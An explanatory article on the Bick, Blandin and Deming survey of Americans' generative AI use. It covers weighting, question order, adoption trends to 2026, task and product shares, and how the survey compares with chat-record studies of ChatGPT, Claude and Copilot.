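# How much Americans use generative AI, and for what: the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming

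## The survey and what it counts as use

Generative AI is software that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. The best-known example is ChatGPT, released in November 2022. To estimate generative AI's effect on jobs and productivity, economists first need to know how many people use it, and how much. In 2024 Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt University and David Deming of Harvard University began asking a national sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 about their use. They added the questions to the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey that began in 2020 to track the labor market during the pandemic. After a pilot in June 2024, they asked the full set of questions in August and have repeated it every quarter since. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve Board,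 calls the RPS the best source for the share of the US labor force that uses generative AI at work.

### Who answers

Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, collects about 5,000 responses per wave from a panel of about 15 million people who have signed up to take surveys. Because the panel is not a random sample of the country, the researchers give Qualtrics targets for sex, age, race, education, marital status, income and region, and correct the remaining imbalances with weights.

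The benchmark for those weights is the Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's monthly labor force survey. The RPS repeats many CPS questions word for word, so the two samples are easy to compare. An algorithm called raking adjusts each respondent's weight, one characteristic after another, until the weighted sample matches the CPS on all of them. For the 2024 waves, raking used 48 statistics with 295 categories, according to the online appendix to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. Before weighting, the sample was already fairly close to the CPS. In August and November 2024, 11.7% of respondents were 18 to 24 years old, against 15.0% in the CPS, and 32.9% had no more than a high school education, against 37.1%. The widest gap was in income, with 31.4% of respondents having a household income of $50,000 or less, against 26.1% in the CPS. Unemployed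 people were also overrepresented, at 8.0% against 3.2%.

Weights can't correct for traits that the CPS does not measure, and the main concern here is comfort with technology. *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants earn between $1.65 and $2.75 for a survey of about ten minutes. People who take such surveys may well have started using chatbots earlier than other people.

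### The questions and three meanings of "use"

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in the first version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, set out the original order of the questions:

1. Respondents read a definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and answer whether they had heard of it before the survey. Anyone who answers no skips the rest.
2. Respondents with a job answer "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"
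3. Those who say yes report how many days they used it last week and for how long, and then which products they used and for which tasks.
4. All remaining respondents answer "Do you use Generative AI outside your job?" (people without a job see only the first part of the question). Users then get a similar set of follow-ups.

The yes-or-no wording comes from a 1984 CPS supplement, in which the government asked workers whether they used a computer for their job. The economists copied it to compare the spread of generative AI with that of computers.

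The survey's "Do you use" questions set no minimum, so both someone who opens ChatGPT once a month and someone who has it open all day can truthfully answer yes. Most of the survey's headline figures are adoption rates, meaning the share of people who answer yes. The rate for use at work is a share of employed respondents, while the rates for use outside work and for overall use are shares of all adults aged 18 to 64.

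A looser measure, ever-use, counts anyone who has tried a tool even once. The Pew Research Center used it in February 2024, when 23% of US adults and 27% of those aged 18 to 64 said they had ever used ChatGPT. A stricter measure is use last week. RPS respondents who say they use generative AI for their job then answer "Did you use Generative AI for your job LAST WEEK?" Since November 2024, the answer options have been no, one workday, more than one workday and every workday.

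Pew's figure also gives some reassurance about the panel, because Pew drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. The February 2025 revision of Bick and colleagues' paper compares Pew's 27% with the 29% of RPS respondents who reported using ChatGPT in August and November 2024. The two figures are less comparable than they look, because the share of people who have ever used ChatGPT should be higher than the share who currently use it on any given date, while the growth in use over the six months or more between the surveys would have the opposite effect on the gap.

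In December 2024, the economists made a closer check by putting some of their questions into the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, a monthly online survey of Americans aged 20 to 64 that uses a different provider and panel. Overall adoption was 40.7% in that survey and 39.6% in the RPS. The rates for use at work were 27.1% and 26.5% of workers, and those for use outside work were 35.5% and 33.7% of adults. (All of these are on the original weights.) The surveys agreed less well on daily use at work, with 6.6% of workers in the second panel using generative AI every workday, against 9.0% in the RPS. The headline rates, at least, do not seem to depend on a quirk of the Qualtrics panel. But both panels are online and both were asked the economists' own questions, so this check could have missed a fault in the questions.

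### The awareness experiment and the revised figures

Step 1 had such a fault. In August 2025 the economists randomly split their respondents into two groups. The first group answered the questions in the old order, starting with whether they had heard of generative AI. The second went straight to the questions about use, and only people who said they did not use it had to give a reason. One of the options was that they had never heard of it. In the first group, 79.6% reported having heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% in the second. Among those who had heard of it, about the same share used it in both groups. The old order had therefore screened out users as well as non-users, making the measured adoption rate too low.

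Bick and colleagues suspect that some respondents falsely said they hadn't heard of generative AI because they guessed that a no would mean fewer questions. This is plausible, since respondents earned about two dollars for the whole survey. Others may have answered no honestly, because plenty of people could use ChatGPT every week without knowing the phrase "generative AI".

To correct the August 2025 data, the economists gave users in the old-order group more weight relative to non-users until that group's usage rates matched the other group's. They then applied the same adjustment to the 2024 waves, in which everyone had answered in the old order. Awareness was 1.11 times as high under the new order. Multiplying the old overall rate of 39.6% by 1.11 gives a rough estimate of 44%, close to the 45% from the full procedure.

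Applying the 2025 correction to 2024 assumes that the order of the questions had the same effect in both years. The main evidence for this is that awareness under the old order barely changed, from 79.4% in August 2024 to 79.6% a year later. The February 2025 paper reported 74.5% awareness for the two 2024 waves combined, which is hard to reconcile with those figures unless the weights or samples differ. I would treat the revised 2024 numbers as better than the old ones, but less reliable than those from August 2025 onward.

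As a result, three sets of figures for 2024 are in circulation, all under the same title:

| Version | Waves | Adults using it for any purpose | Workers using it for work | Workers using it for work last week | Workers using it every workday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, September 2024 | August 2024 | 39.4% | 28.0% | 24.2% | 10.6% |
| Working paper, February 2025 | August and November 2024 | 39.6% | 26.5% | 22.9% | 9.0% |
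| *Management Science*, 2026 | August and November 2024, reweighted | 45% | 33.3% in August, 31.0% in November | 27% | 10% |

The label "working paper" doesn't reliably show which figures a copy contains, because the St. Louis Fed's working-paper version also has the 45% figure.

The authors describe the adjustment as modest and say it leaves the qualitative patterns unchanged, but at least one headline comparison did change. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC was released, 25% of American workers used a computer for their job. In the February 2025 paper, the authors put the figure for generative AI at 27% two years after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that it had spread through workplaces about as fast as the PC. In the *Management Science* version, they conclude that it has spread faster.

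### Days of use

The fullest breakdown by days of use is for November 2024, on the revised weights. That month, 31.0% of workers used generative AI for their job: 9.1% had used it every workday of the previous week, 9.6% on several days, 7.7% on one day, and 4.6% not at all that week. Adoption outside work was higher, at 39.3% of adults, but only 4.4% had used it every day that week. Another 13.9% had used it on several days, 13.7% on one day, and 7.2% not at all.

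About 29% of people who used generative AI for work did so daily, compared with 11% of those who used it outside work. Part of that gap comes from how daily use is defined. At work it means every workday, which is five days a week for most people, while outside work it means all seven days.

Most people who used generative AI for their job also used it outside work. In November 2024, 46.3% of adults used it at all, 7 points more than the share who used it outside work, so about 7% of adults used it only for their job. About 23% of adults used it for their job (31.0% of the roughly 74% who were employed), which implies that about seven in ten of these workers also used it outside work.

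### The trend to 2026

The economists publish their results through FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database, in data series that include *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, *Adoption Rate for Work*, *Adoption Rate Outside of Work* and *Use Last Week Outside of Work*. Together with the weekly figures for work from Allen and from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, they give this picture, with all the 2024 figures on revised weights:

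| Wave | Any purpose (adults) | For work (workers) | For work, last week (workers) | Outside work (adults) | Outside work, last week (adults) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% | 28.2% | 36.0% | 28.7% |
| November 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% | 26.4% | 39.3% | 32.0% |
| November 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% | 35.2% | 49.7% | 42.7% |
| May 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% | 39.2% | 54.8% | 47.9% |

Adoption for work fell between the first two waves, then rose every quarter through May 2026. The initial drop would be about two standard errors if the waves were simple random samples, but weighting makes the true uncertainty larger, so the drop may well be noise.

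Outside work, the gap between saying "I use it" and having used it last week has narrowed. In August 2024 about 80% of non-work users had used generative AI in the previous week. By May 2026 it was 87%. At work there was much less change, from 85% to 87%. Daily use at work grew too, from 9.1% of workers in November 2024 to 12% a year later, but only in step with adoption: daily users were 29% of work users in both waves. Over that year the growth at work came from more people using generative AI, with no sign that the typical user turned to it on more days. (Time per day is a separate measure, which a later section takes up.)

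In May 2026, 7% of adults used generative AI only for their job, the same share as in November 2024. Overall adoption rose 15.5 percentage points over those eighteen months, and use outside work rose by the same amount.

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, the economists' own website, reports one later wave, from August 2026, with overall adoption at 60.8%, a point lower than in May. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the standard error on a change between two waves would be about one point even with purely random samples of 5,000. The tracker also reports that 40.5% of employed respondents "used" generative AI for work and that adoption at work is about 44%. The past tense suggests that the 40.5% refers to use last week, in which case the comparable figure for May is 39.2%. The gap between the 40.5% and the 45.2% probably reflects a different measure rather than a fall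 in use.

### Unnoticed use, and the lower figures from firms

All of these figures depend on respondents knowing that they are using generative AI. Typing a prompt into ChatGPT is an obvious case, but many people may not think to count accepting a sentence suggested by an email program. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the adoption rates in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* as a lower bound. That seems right for unnoticed use, though a panel of unusually keen technology users would bias the figures upward.

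Surveys of firms usually give much lower numbers. At the end of 2025, about 18% of firms in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey used AI, compared with 41% of workers in the RPS that November. Allen attributes the gap mainly to counting firms rather than workers: about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ over half of all workers and are the most likely to use AI. When economists at the Atlanta Fed surveyed executives and weighted the answers by employment, they found that 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI, a figure that includes many people who don't use it themselves. The wording of the question also affects the results. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". When it began asking about any business function, the measured rate rose from about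 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

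## What people use it for, and with which products

In the August 2024 wave, Bick and colleagues asked users what they did with generative AI. People who had used it for their job in the previous week saw a list of ten tasks, ticked every one it had helped them with, and could write in others. They then ranked the tasks they had ticked by how helpful generative AI had been. People who had used it outside work did the same with a different list.

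The ticks measure how common a use is. The ranking comes closer to measuring value, but it only compares each person's own uses. Everyone who ticked something has a top task, even if generative AI barely helped with it.

All the task figures here come from the September 2024 version of the paper and use its original weights. The later reweighting mainly raised the number of users, so it should have changed the shares among users much less. Those shares are percentages of the people who had used generative AI in the previous week. In that week, 24.2% of workers used it for their job and 25.9% of adults used it outside work. These groups probably included about 850 and 1,100 respondents, so the margin of error on most of the task shares is three points or more.

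### Tasks at work

| Task at work | Ticked | Ranked first or second | Ranked first or second, among those who ticked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing communications | 56.9% | 38.4% | 67% |
| Searching for facts or information | 49.4% | 17.7% | 36% |
| Documentation or detailed instructions | 47.8% | 13.6% | 28% |
| Interpreting, translating or summarizing | 47.1% | 23.0% | 49% |
| Administrative tasks | 45.7% | 26.8% | 59% |
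| Coding software | 42.3% | 13.8% | 33% |
| Data analysis or visualization | 37.1% | 8.3% | 22% |
| Support with customers or coworkers | 30.1% | 11.6% | 39% |
| Generating or developing new ideas | 29.6% | 13.2% | 45% |
| Tutoring or educational assistance | 24.9% | 3.5% | 14% |

(Another 3.1% wrote in a task of their own. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.)

Writing comes first on both measures. The next four tasks are too close together in the "ticked" column for their order to mean much, but they differ clearly in how often users ranked them among their two most helpful uses. Nearly half of users had asked for documentation or detailed instructions, but only 28% of those users ranked it in their top two. About as many ticked administrative tasks, and 59% of them ranked it that highly. People seem to ask for detailed instructions often, but in passing, and get their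 main benefit from other uses. The pattern is even stronger for data analysis. By contrast, fewer than a third of users ticked new ideas, but 45% of those who did ranked it near the top.

Part of this comes from how the last column is calculated. Anyone who ticked only one or two tasks automatically has all of them in the top two, so a task that is often someone's only use will score high in that column. This may well raise the figure for writing.

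The shares of users who ticked each task add up to 414%, or about 4.1 tasks per user. If everyone had ticked at least two tasks, the shares who ranked each task in their top two would add up to 200%, but they add up to only about 170%. Assuming that everyone ticked at least one task and that a single tick counts as a first place, roughly 30% of users ticked just one task and the others averaged more than five, so the average of 4.1 describes a typical user poorly.

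### Tasks outside work

| Task outside work | Ticked | Ranked first or second | Ranked first or second, among those who ticked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal assistance (lists, schedules, etc.) | 41.0% | 21.1% | 51% |
| Ideas or prompts for creative projects | 40.8% | 20.4% | 50% |
| Writing communications | 37.8% | 26.8% | 71% |
| Interpreting, translating or summarizing | 37.4% | 22.8% | 61% |
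| Entertainment recommendations | 36.2% | 12.2% | 34% |
| Health and wellness | 31.8% | 11.8% | 37% |
| Recipes and cooking | 31.8% | 10.7% | 34% |
| Tutoring or educational assistance | 25.5% | 11.8% | 46% |
| Support with friends or family | 20.6% | 9.0% | 44% |
| Home improvement | 18.7% | 3.2% | 17% |
| Other | 8.3% | 6.1% | 73% |

Outside work, no use stands out as much as writing does at work. Between 36% and 41% of users reported each of five tasks, with writing third. But as at work, more people rank writing first or second than any other task. More than a third of users had asked for entertainment recommendations, but only a third of those users ranked them near the top, a pattern similar to that for detailed instructions at work.

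Only writing, interpreting and tutoring are worded the same on both lists. Writing was much more common at work (56.9% against 37.8% outside work), and so was interpreting (47.1% against 37.4%). Almost equal shares of users ticked tutoring at work and outside it, but it was among the top two uses for 11.8% of users outside work and only 3.5% at work. August is a poor month for measuring tutoring because most students are on vacation.

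The list of uses outside work has no option for looking up facts, which almost half of users ticked on the list for work. Someone who had asked ChatGPT about a historical date or a tax rule outside work would have had to write it in under "other" or leave it out. That may be one reason why "other" was more common outside work, and why most people who used it ranked it so highly. A 2026 Pew survey with different options suggests that the omission could be large. EMARKETER's summary of it, *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*, reports that 42% of employed adults use chatbots to search for information, the most common reason, while 38% use them to complete tasks at work.

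The shares of users who ticked each task outside work add up to 330%, which means an average of 3.3 tasks per user, compared with 4.1 at work. Both lists named ten tasks, so their length doesn't explain the difference, but the choice of tasks might. The work list is mostly broad activities, such as writing and searching, that come up in many jobs. Several of the options outside work are topics, such as recipes and home improvement, that many people had no reason to ask about in a given week. I wouldn't conclude from these totals that people use generative AI in more varied ways at work.

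### How much a tick can mean

Respondents can tick a task however little they used AI for it. Translating one sentence counts as much as translating for a week, so the shares are not shares of time. They also don't show whether the result was good or whether the user discarded it and started again.

The categories also overlap. A worker who drafts a reply to a customer's complaint could reasonably tick writing, customer support and administrative tasks, so the 4.1 tasks per user probably include some work counted more than once.

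Of the 24.2% of American workers who had used generative AI for their job that week, 56.9% had used it for writing, which is about 14% of all workers.

By the same conversion, if 42.3% of these users had coded with generative AI, they made up about 10% of all workers, which seems surprisingly high. In the same wave, 46% of people in computer and mathematical occupations had used generative AI for their job in the previous week. Even if all of those users had ticked coding, these occupations would need to employ more than a fifth of the workforce to account for the 10%, which is several times their actual share. Most of the people who ticked coding must therefore have had other jobs.

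Some of those people were probably writing code, or something like it. Managers were about as likely as computer workers to use generative AI at work (49.0% versus 49.6%), and a manager who asks ChatGPT for a spreadsheet formula or a short script could reasonably tick "coding software". Others may have misread the option, since "coding" also means assigning billing codes in a medical office. Some respondents probably ticked boxes without much thought.

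*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used records of actual conversations, found that programming made up a relatively small share of use, much lower than the survey's figure for coding. The two findings are compatible because many people can each ask for a little code, and programmers also use other tools. The 42% is believable as the share of users who got some help with code or formulas during the week. The 13.8% who ranked coding first or second, about 3% of all workers, is a better guide to how many rely on generative AI for it.

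Since August 2025 the economists have also asked about tasks specific to each respondent's occupation, which avoids some of these problems.

### Products

The economists also gave users a list of products and asked which ones they used. Users could pick several and write in others. Unlike the task figures, the published product figures are shares of all adults aged 18 to 64, including those who don't use generative AI.

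On the revised weights, 32.3% of adults used ChatGPT in August and November 2024, according to the online appendix by Bick and colleagues. Google's Gemini followed at 19.0%, and 15.8% used generative AI built into other software, such as Microsoft Copilot. Smaller shares used the programming assistant GitHub Copilot (5.6%), the image generator Midjourney (4.4%), Anthropic's chatbot Claude (4.4%) and other products (11.1% in total). About seven in ten generative AI users used ChatGPT. The shares add up to 93% of adults, or about two products per user.

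These figures were revised along with the adoption rates. In the February 2025 version, which used the original weights, Bick and colleagues reported 28.1% for ChatGPT, 16.6% for Gemini and 14.1% for embedded products.

Two of the smaller categories are hard to interpret. The figure for embedded products is probably too low, since people are most likely to overlook generative AI when it is built into another product. GitHub Copilot's share looks high for a tool made for programmers, and some respondents who picked it may have meant Microsoft's Copilot.

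The economists checked their results against a second online panel, the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, which gave similar figures in December 2024: 34.1% for ChatGPT, 19.4% for Gemini and 13.6% for embedded products.

Comparisons with outside surveys are less clear. In April 2024 a YouGov survey found that 18% of US adults used ChatGPT at least weekly. The February 2025 paper compares this with 19% in the RPS, but the RPS waves came four and seven months later and left out people over 64, so a larger gap would not have been surprising. Pew's 27% is about five points below the revised RPS figure, a wider gap than before the revision. Growth in use between the surveys could explain the gap, but Pew is now less useful as confirmation.

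These product shares are two years old. The economists still ask about products, but other surveys have more recent figures. In February 2026, 44% of US adults said they ever use ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). That total includes people aged 65 and over, only 19% of whom use it. The last column below excludes them and weights Pew's other age groups by their share of the population to give a rough equivalent for ages 18 to 64.

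| Product | RPS, late 2024, ages 18–64 (revised weights) | Pew, February 2026, all adults | Pew, February 2026, ages 18–64 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 32.3% | 44% | 51% |
| Gemini | 19.0% | 24% | 29% |
| Microsoft Copilot | counted under embedded products | 17% | 20% |
| Meta AI | not listed separately | 14% | 15% |
| Grok | not listed separately | 8% | 9% |
| Claude | 4.4% | 6% | 8% |

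ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each had at least 50% more users than in late 2024, and their ranking was unchanged. The questions are similar enough for a rough comparison. In 2024 Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) gives newer figures for people who say they "ever use" them. That wording is closer to the RPS's "Do you use", although it may still include more occasional users.

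Gemini's current share is much less certain than ChatGPT's. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* reports Edison Research surveys in which the share of US adults who had used ChatGPT in the past week rose from 36% in February to 43% in May 2026, while Gemini's share rose from 25% to 38%. Edison's February figure for weekly use of Gemini is slightly higher than Pew's figure for people who ever use it, even though weekly users should be a smaller group. This may be because Google has put Gemini into its search engine, email and phones, so respondents must decide for themselves what counts as using it. Edison's figures may also run high in general, since its 65% for weekly use of AI exceeds the 61.8% of working-age adults in the RPS who said that same month that they used generative AI at all.

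## Detailed job tasks, and how the answers compare with chat records

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, the economists and their coauthor Tyler Schumacher of Vanderbilt University reported the first four waves of answers to the survey's occupation-specific task questions. Nearly 14,000 workers took part between August 2025 and May 2026.

### Ten tasks for each occupation

The tasks come from O\*NET, a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It lists about 2,000 "detailed work activities", such as "prepare research reports", which is far too many for one questionnaire. Bick and colleagues therefore narrow the list for each worker:

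1. Respondents type in their occupation and choose from suggested titles. If they choose none, an algorithm proposes the five likeliest occupations. About 4% of workers reject those too, and the economists drop them.
2. Respondents see the ten activities that O\*NET rates as most important in their occupation and tick the ones they personally perform. On average they tick 4.7.
3. Those who use generative AI for their job then answer "For which of these activities do you regularly use Generative AI?"

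The task-level adoption rate is the share of workers performing a task who use generative AI for it. Suppose 150 respondents see "prepare research reports" on their list and 100 say they do it. Of those 100, 70 use generative AI for their job, and 60 of those 70 say it regularly helps them with research reports. The adoption rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%. This calculation includes the 30 who don't use generative AI for their job, whereas the 2024 task shares covered only users, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

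The word "regularly" also makes this question stricter than the survey's main question, so someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a report twice a year probably wouldn't tick the box.

### Widespread but shallow

The highest rates of use are for reading documents to gather technical information (61.3%), preparing research reports (60.7%), designing integrated computer systems (59.5%) and analyzing data for trends (57.5%). No respondents reported using generative AI to drive trucks, collect specimens from patients or present menus to customers. Most of the tasks with no reported use are physical or done face to face. One exception is recording service or repair activities, which sounds like paperwork that a chatbot could help with.

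The highest and lowest rates are imprecise. The four waves collected about 65,000 answers on tasks that respondents perform, an average of roughly 30 for each of O\*NET's activities, though common activities have far more. With 30 answers, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 17 points. Bick and colleagues left out tasks with fewer than 20 answers, but even if a tenth of the workers who perform a task used AI for it, a sample of 20 would include no users about 12% of the time.

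The overall distribution is more reliable. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow":

| Adoption rate | Share of tasks | Share of occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 25.7% | 0.8% |
| 10–20% | 31.2% | 17.9% |
| 20–30% | 21.6% | 12.7% |
| 30–40% | 10.5% | 13.7% |
| 40–50% | 8.1% | 14.8% |
| 50–60% | 2.7% | 14.2% |
| 60–70% | 0.1% | 10.0% |
| 70–80% | 0% | 14.9% |
| 80–90% | 0% | 0.8% |

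(Tasks and occupations with more respondents count for more in these shares.)

Over 40% of tasks have adoption rates above 20%, but fewer than 3% of tasks have rates above 50%, and none has a rate above 70%. Sampling error can't explain the lack of higher rates, since it would tend to push the measured rates for some tasks above their true rates.

Usage rates are much higher for occupations than for individual tasks because anyone who uses generative AI for any part of the job counts as a user. For instance, 81.2% of computer programmers use it at work, but they don't all use it for the same tasks. Task rates are also low partly because O\*NET's list is long. The more finely it divides a job, the fewer people will use AI for any one task.

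The table implies that workers regularly use generative AI for an average of about 20% of the listed tasks they perform. Roughly 40% of workers used it for their job in these waves, so the typical user seems to get regular help with about half of those tasks.

Other economists have tried to predict which tasks AI could speed up, giving each task an "exposure" score. Bick and colleagues find that these scores explain between 7% and 44% of the differences in adoption across tasks. They also find that the scores predict far too much use in some clerical jobs. For medical secretaries, predicted use was 61% and actual use was 16.8%.

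### Differences between workers who do the same task

In most tasks, some workers use generative AI but most don't. Bick and colleagues tested what best predicts whether a worker uses it for a given task. The task explains about 11% of the variation. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to only 13%. Adding each worker's tendency to use AI across all their tasks raises it to 44%.

The person therefore matters much more than the task, although part of this result is nearly automatic. More than half of workers don't use generative AI for their job at all, so their answer is the same for every task they perform. The worker's "general tendency" also includes things that are not really personal, such as whether the employer pays for a chatbot or bans it.

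Bick and colleagues' preferred explanation is learning. In their model, workers use generative AI for a task when the gain in productivity outweighs the difficulty of adopting it. Some of that difficulty comes from the task, which may involve confidential data, for example. The rest comes from the worker having to find out what the technology is good at and how to prompt it. Once workers have learned this for one task, they can use what they learned on others.

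One of their three tests of this idea compares workers who share a task but differ in the rest of their work. Suppose two office managers both schedule meetings, but one also analyzes sales data, for which many people use AI, while the other orders supplies, for which few do. If experience carries over, the first manager should be more likely to use AI for scheduling. Enthusiasts use AI for everything, so its use in different tasks would be correlated even if experience didn't carry over. To avoid this problem, the economists predict each worker's use of AI in their other tasks from how often other people use it for those tasks. Within broad occupation groups, a 10-point rise in the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI increases the chance of using it for the task in question by about 5.5 points.

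The main weakness is the assumption that, within a broad occupation group, people keen on technology don't end up in jobs with more tasks suited to AI. Comparing workers in the same detailed occupation would be more convincing, but their tasks differ too little to give a precise estimate. That comparison lowered the estimate from 5.5 points to 1.3, with a standard error of 3.4, which is consistent with both no effect and the original estimate. The pattern could also come from employers. A company whose staff analyze a lot of data may buy everyone a subscription, including people who mostly schedule meetings. The other two tests, based on past use and on use at home, also fit the learning explanation, but none of the three rules out such alternatives.

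### What a chat share measures

AI companies can also find out what people use generative AI for by classifying the conversations on their own platforms. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude match a million conversations from free and individual paid accounts to O\*NET tasks. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) similarly classified about 100,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, but allowed several activities per conversation. For ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues classified single messages. Deming, who worked on both that study and the survey, explains in his newsletter, forklightning, that the model classifying each message could read the ten preceding messages for context.

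These studies yield chat shares, meaning the percentage of a platform's chats that belong to each task. A chat share is easy to mistake for an adoption rate, but it combines three quantities:

- ω, the task's share of all the work that people do
- a, the adoption rate for the task
- n, the number of chats it takes to get help with the task once

The number of chats about a task is proportional to ω × a × n. The task's share of all chats is this product divided by the sum of the products for all tasks.

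In a hypothetical economy with only two tasks, 80 workers write reports and 20 fix software. 25% of the report writers use AI for the task, with one chat each, and 50% of the software workers do, with six chats each. That makes 20 chats about reports and 60 about software. Software then has 75% of all chats, three times the share of reports, although its adoption rate is only twice as high and it has half as many users. If each software problem took one chat instead of six, reports would have 67% of the chats and software 33%.

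The value of n depends partly on what a company counts as a chat. OpenAI counts every message, so six messages trying to fix a bug count six times. Anthropic and Microsoft count whole conversations, so the same six messages might count once.

Chat records contain no information about people who never use the platform, so they cannot produce an adoption rate on their own. The survey can, however, produce something close to a chat share. Bick and colleagues took every case of a respondent using generative AI for a task and calculated what percentage of these cases each task accounts for. This is the chat share without n (67% and 33% in the example). They then compared the four sources across 332 broader O\*NET activities, into which the detailed ones are grouped:

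| Source | Data | Correlation with survey | Rank correlation with survey | Largest activity | Ten largest activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | August 2025 to May 2026 | – | – | 4.1% | 22.2% |
| ChatGPT | February 2026 release | 0.11 | 0.40 | 15.1% | 53.0% |
| Claude | March 2025 release | 0.34 | 0.57 | 16.7% | 46.0% |
| Copilot | January to September 2024 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 23.2% | 60.8% |

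The correlations are low, but they depend heavily on a few very large categories. For each platform, a single activity accounts for at least half of the total squared difference from the survey. Rank correlations, which compare only the order of the activities, are moderate, and they are higher between platforms (0.62 to 0.69) than between the platforms and the survey. Either the platforms' records all capture real usage that the survey misses, or their classifiers make similar mistakes.

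### Why the survey and the chat records disagree

Bick and colleagues attribute the differences between the survey and the chat records mostly to the classifiers used to label the chats. "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1% of use in the ChatGPT data and 0.1% in the survey. O\*NET lists editing as a task only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. In other jobs, it is part of a larger task, such as preparing reports or drafting legal documents. When a lawyer asks ChatGPT to tighten a contract, the matching O\*NET task is drafting a legal document, but a classifier that has no information about the user's job will probably label it editing.

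That is a good reason not to use chat shares to work out which occupations use AI most. But the survey's 0.1% is also a poor estimate of how much editing people do with AI. The survey's largest category is "direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures", and a manager who ticks that might have used AI to write an email or plan a budget. The chat records are better evidence of what people ask AI to do, while the survey is better evidence of which parts of their jobs they use it for.

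The classifiers' tendency to choose generic labels also casts doubt on one of the ChatGPT study's findings. The researchers linked the classified messages to users' occupations and found that "making decisions and solving problems" ranked first or second in every occupation group with enough data. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that people's use was "so general that it applies to every job". He may be right, but generic labels would make occupations look alike even if people in them used ChatGPT differently.

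A newer OpenAI study, *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), makes more use of occupations. It analyzed more than 800,000 work-related messages from American users who had stated their role when signing up for a business account. It classified 61.5% of the messages as generic work common to many occupations, 21.8% as belonging to the user's own occupation and 16.8% as belonging to someone else's. The large generic share supports Bick and colleagues' view that most chats reveal little about the job behind them. Chin and Richmond see the 16.8% as a sign that AI helps people take on tasks from other occupations. But they still used the conversation to assign each message an activity, and only then compared that activity with the user's occupation, so some of these messages may be ordinary parts of the user's own job that were labeled as another occupation's.

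Each platform also has its own mix of users. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of business ones, but only 3.4% of US employment. The conversation shares are based on the task discussed, and Handa and colleagues warn that this doesn't reveal the user's profession. A question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from someone on a diet. Still, the gap is so wide that programmers are almost certainly overrepresented. The mix of users also affects research that relies on these records. When Yin and Ogut estimated how exposure to AI affects employment, switching from Claude's consumer chats to its business chats reversed the sign of the result.

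Timing may explain some of the disagreement with Copilot, whose conversations all took place at least ten months before the first survey wave. Classifying conversations is also difficult, even for people. Tomlinson and colleagues report that two human reviewers of Copilot conversations scored 0.51 with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and that Microsoft's automated method scored 0.40 against the humans. When Bick and colleagues merged the 332 activities into 37 broader ones, the survey's correlation rose to 0.54 with both ChatGPT and Claude but reached only 0.21 with Copilot. The rise to 0.54 suggests that much of the mismatch with ChatGPT and Claude was between neighboring categories.

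Chat records have advantages over surveys. Handa and colleagues argue that they show what people do rather than what people report doing. They are also far larger and more frequent. OpenAI publishes activity shares for every month, and its usage data now run to September 2026. Survey respondents have to remember which tasks AI helps them with and decide what counts as regular use. The task-level rates are fairly stable, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.76 between the November 2025 wave and the other three, so people are not answering at random, but they could be misremembering in the same way every quarter. The survey also misses everything outside the ten listed activities, so an accountant who uses ChatGPT mainly for a task that O\*NET ranks eleventh cannot report it.

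## Hours of use, time saved and what they add to the share of users

To measure how much work involves generative AI, Bick and colleagues ask people who use it for their job how long they spent "actively using" it, on average, on the days they used it last week. Respondents choose a range. Those who used it in the last four weeks but not last week answer for the four weeks.

### Time per day

The online appendix by Bick and colleagues gives these answers for November 2024, on the revised weights:

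| Use for work last week | Under 15 minutes a day | 15–59 minutes | 1–4 hours | Over 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 31.8% | 47.1% | 19.7% | 1.4% |
| Several days | 15.8% | 53.6% | 28.8% | 1.8% |
| Every workday | 7.5% | 26.9% | 42.8% | 22.9% |
| All work users | 20.3% | 42.8% | 28.6% | 8.3% |

(The last row includes people who had not used it that week.)

Most users spent less than an hour on generative AI on the days they used it. Daily users spent much longer, and 22.9% of them reported more than four hours a day. Since 9.1% of workers were daily users, these heavy users were about 2% of all workers. If they worked eight-hour days, they alone spent more than 1% of the country's work hours using generative AI, which is at least a quarter of the economists' estimate for all workers.

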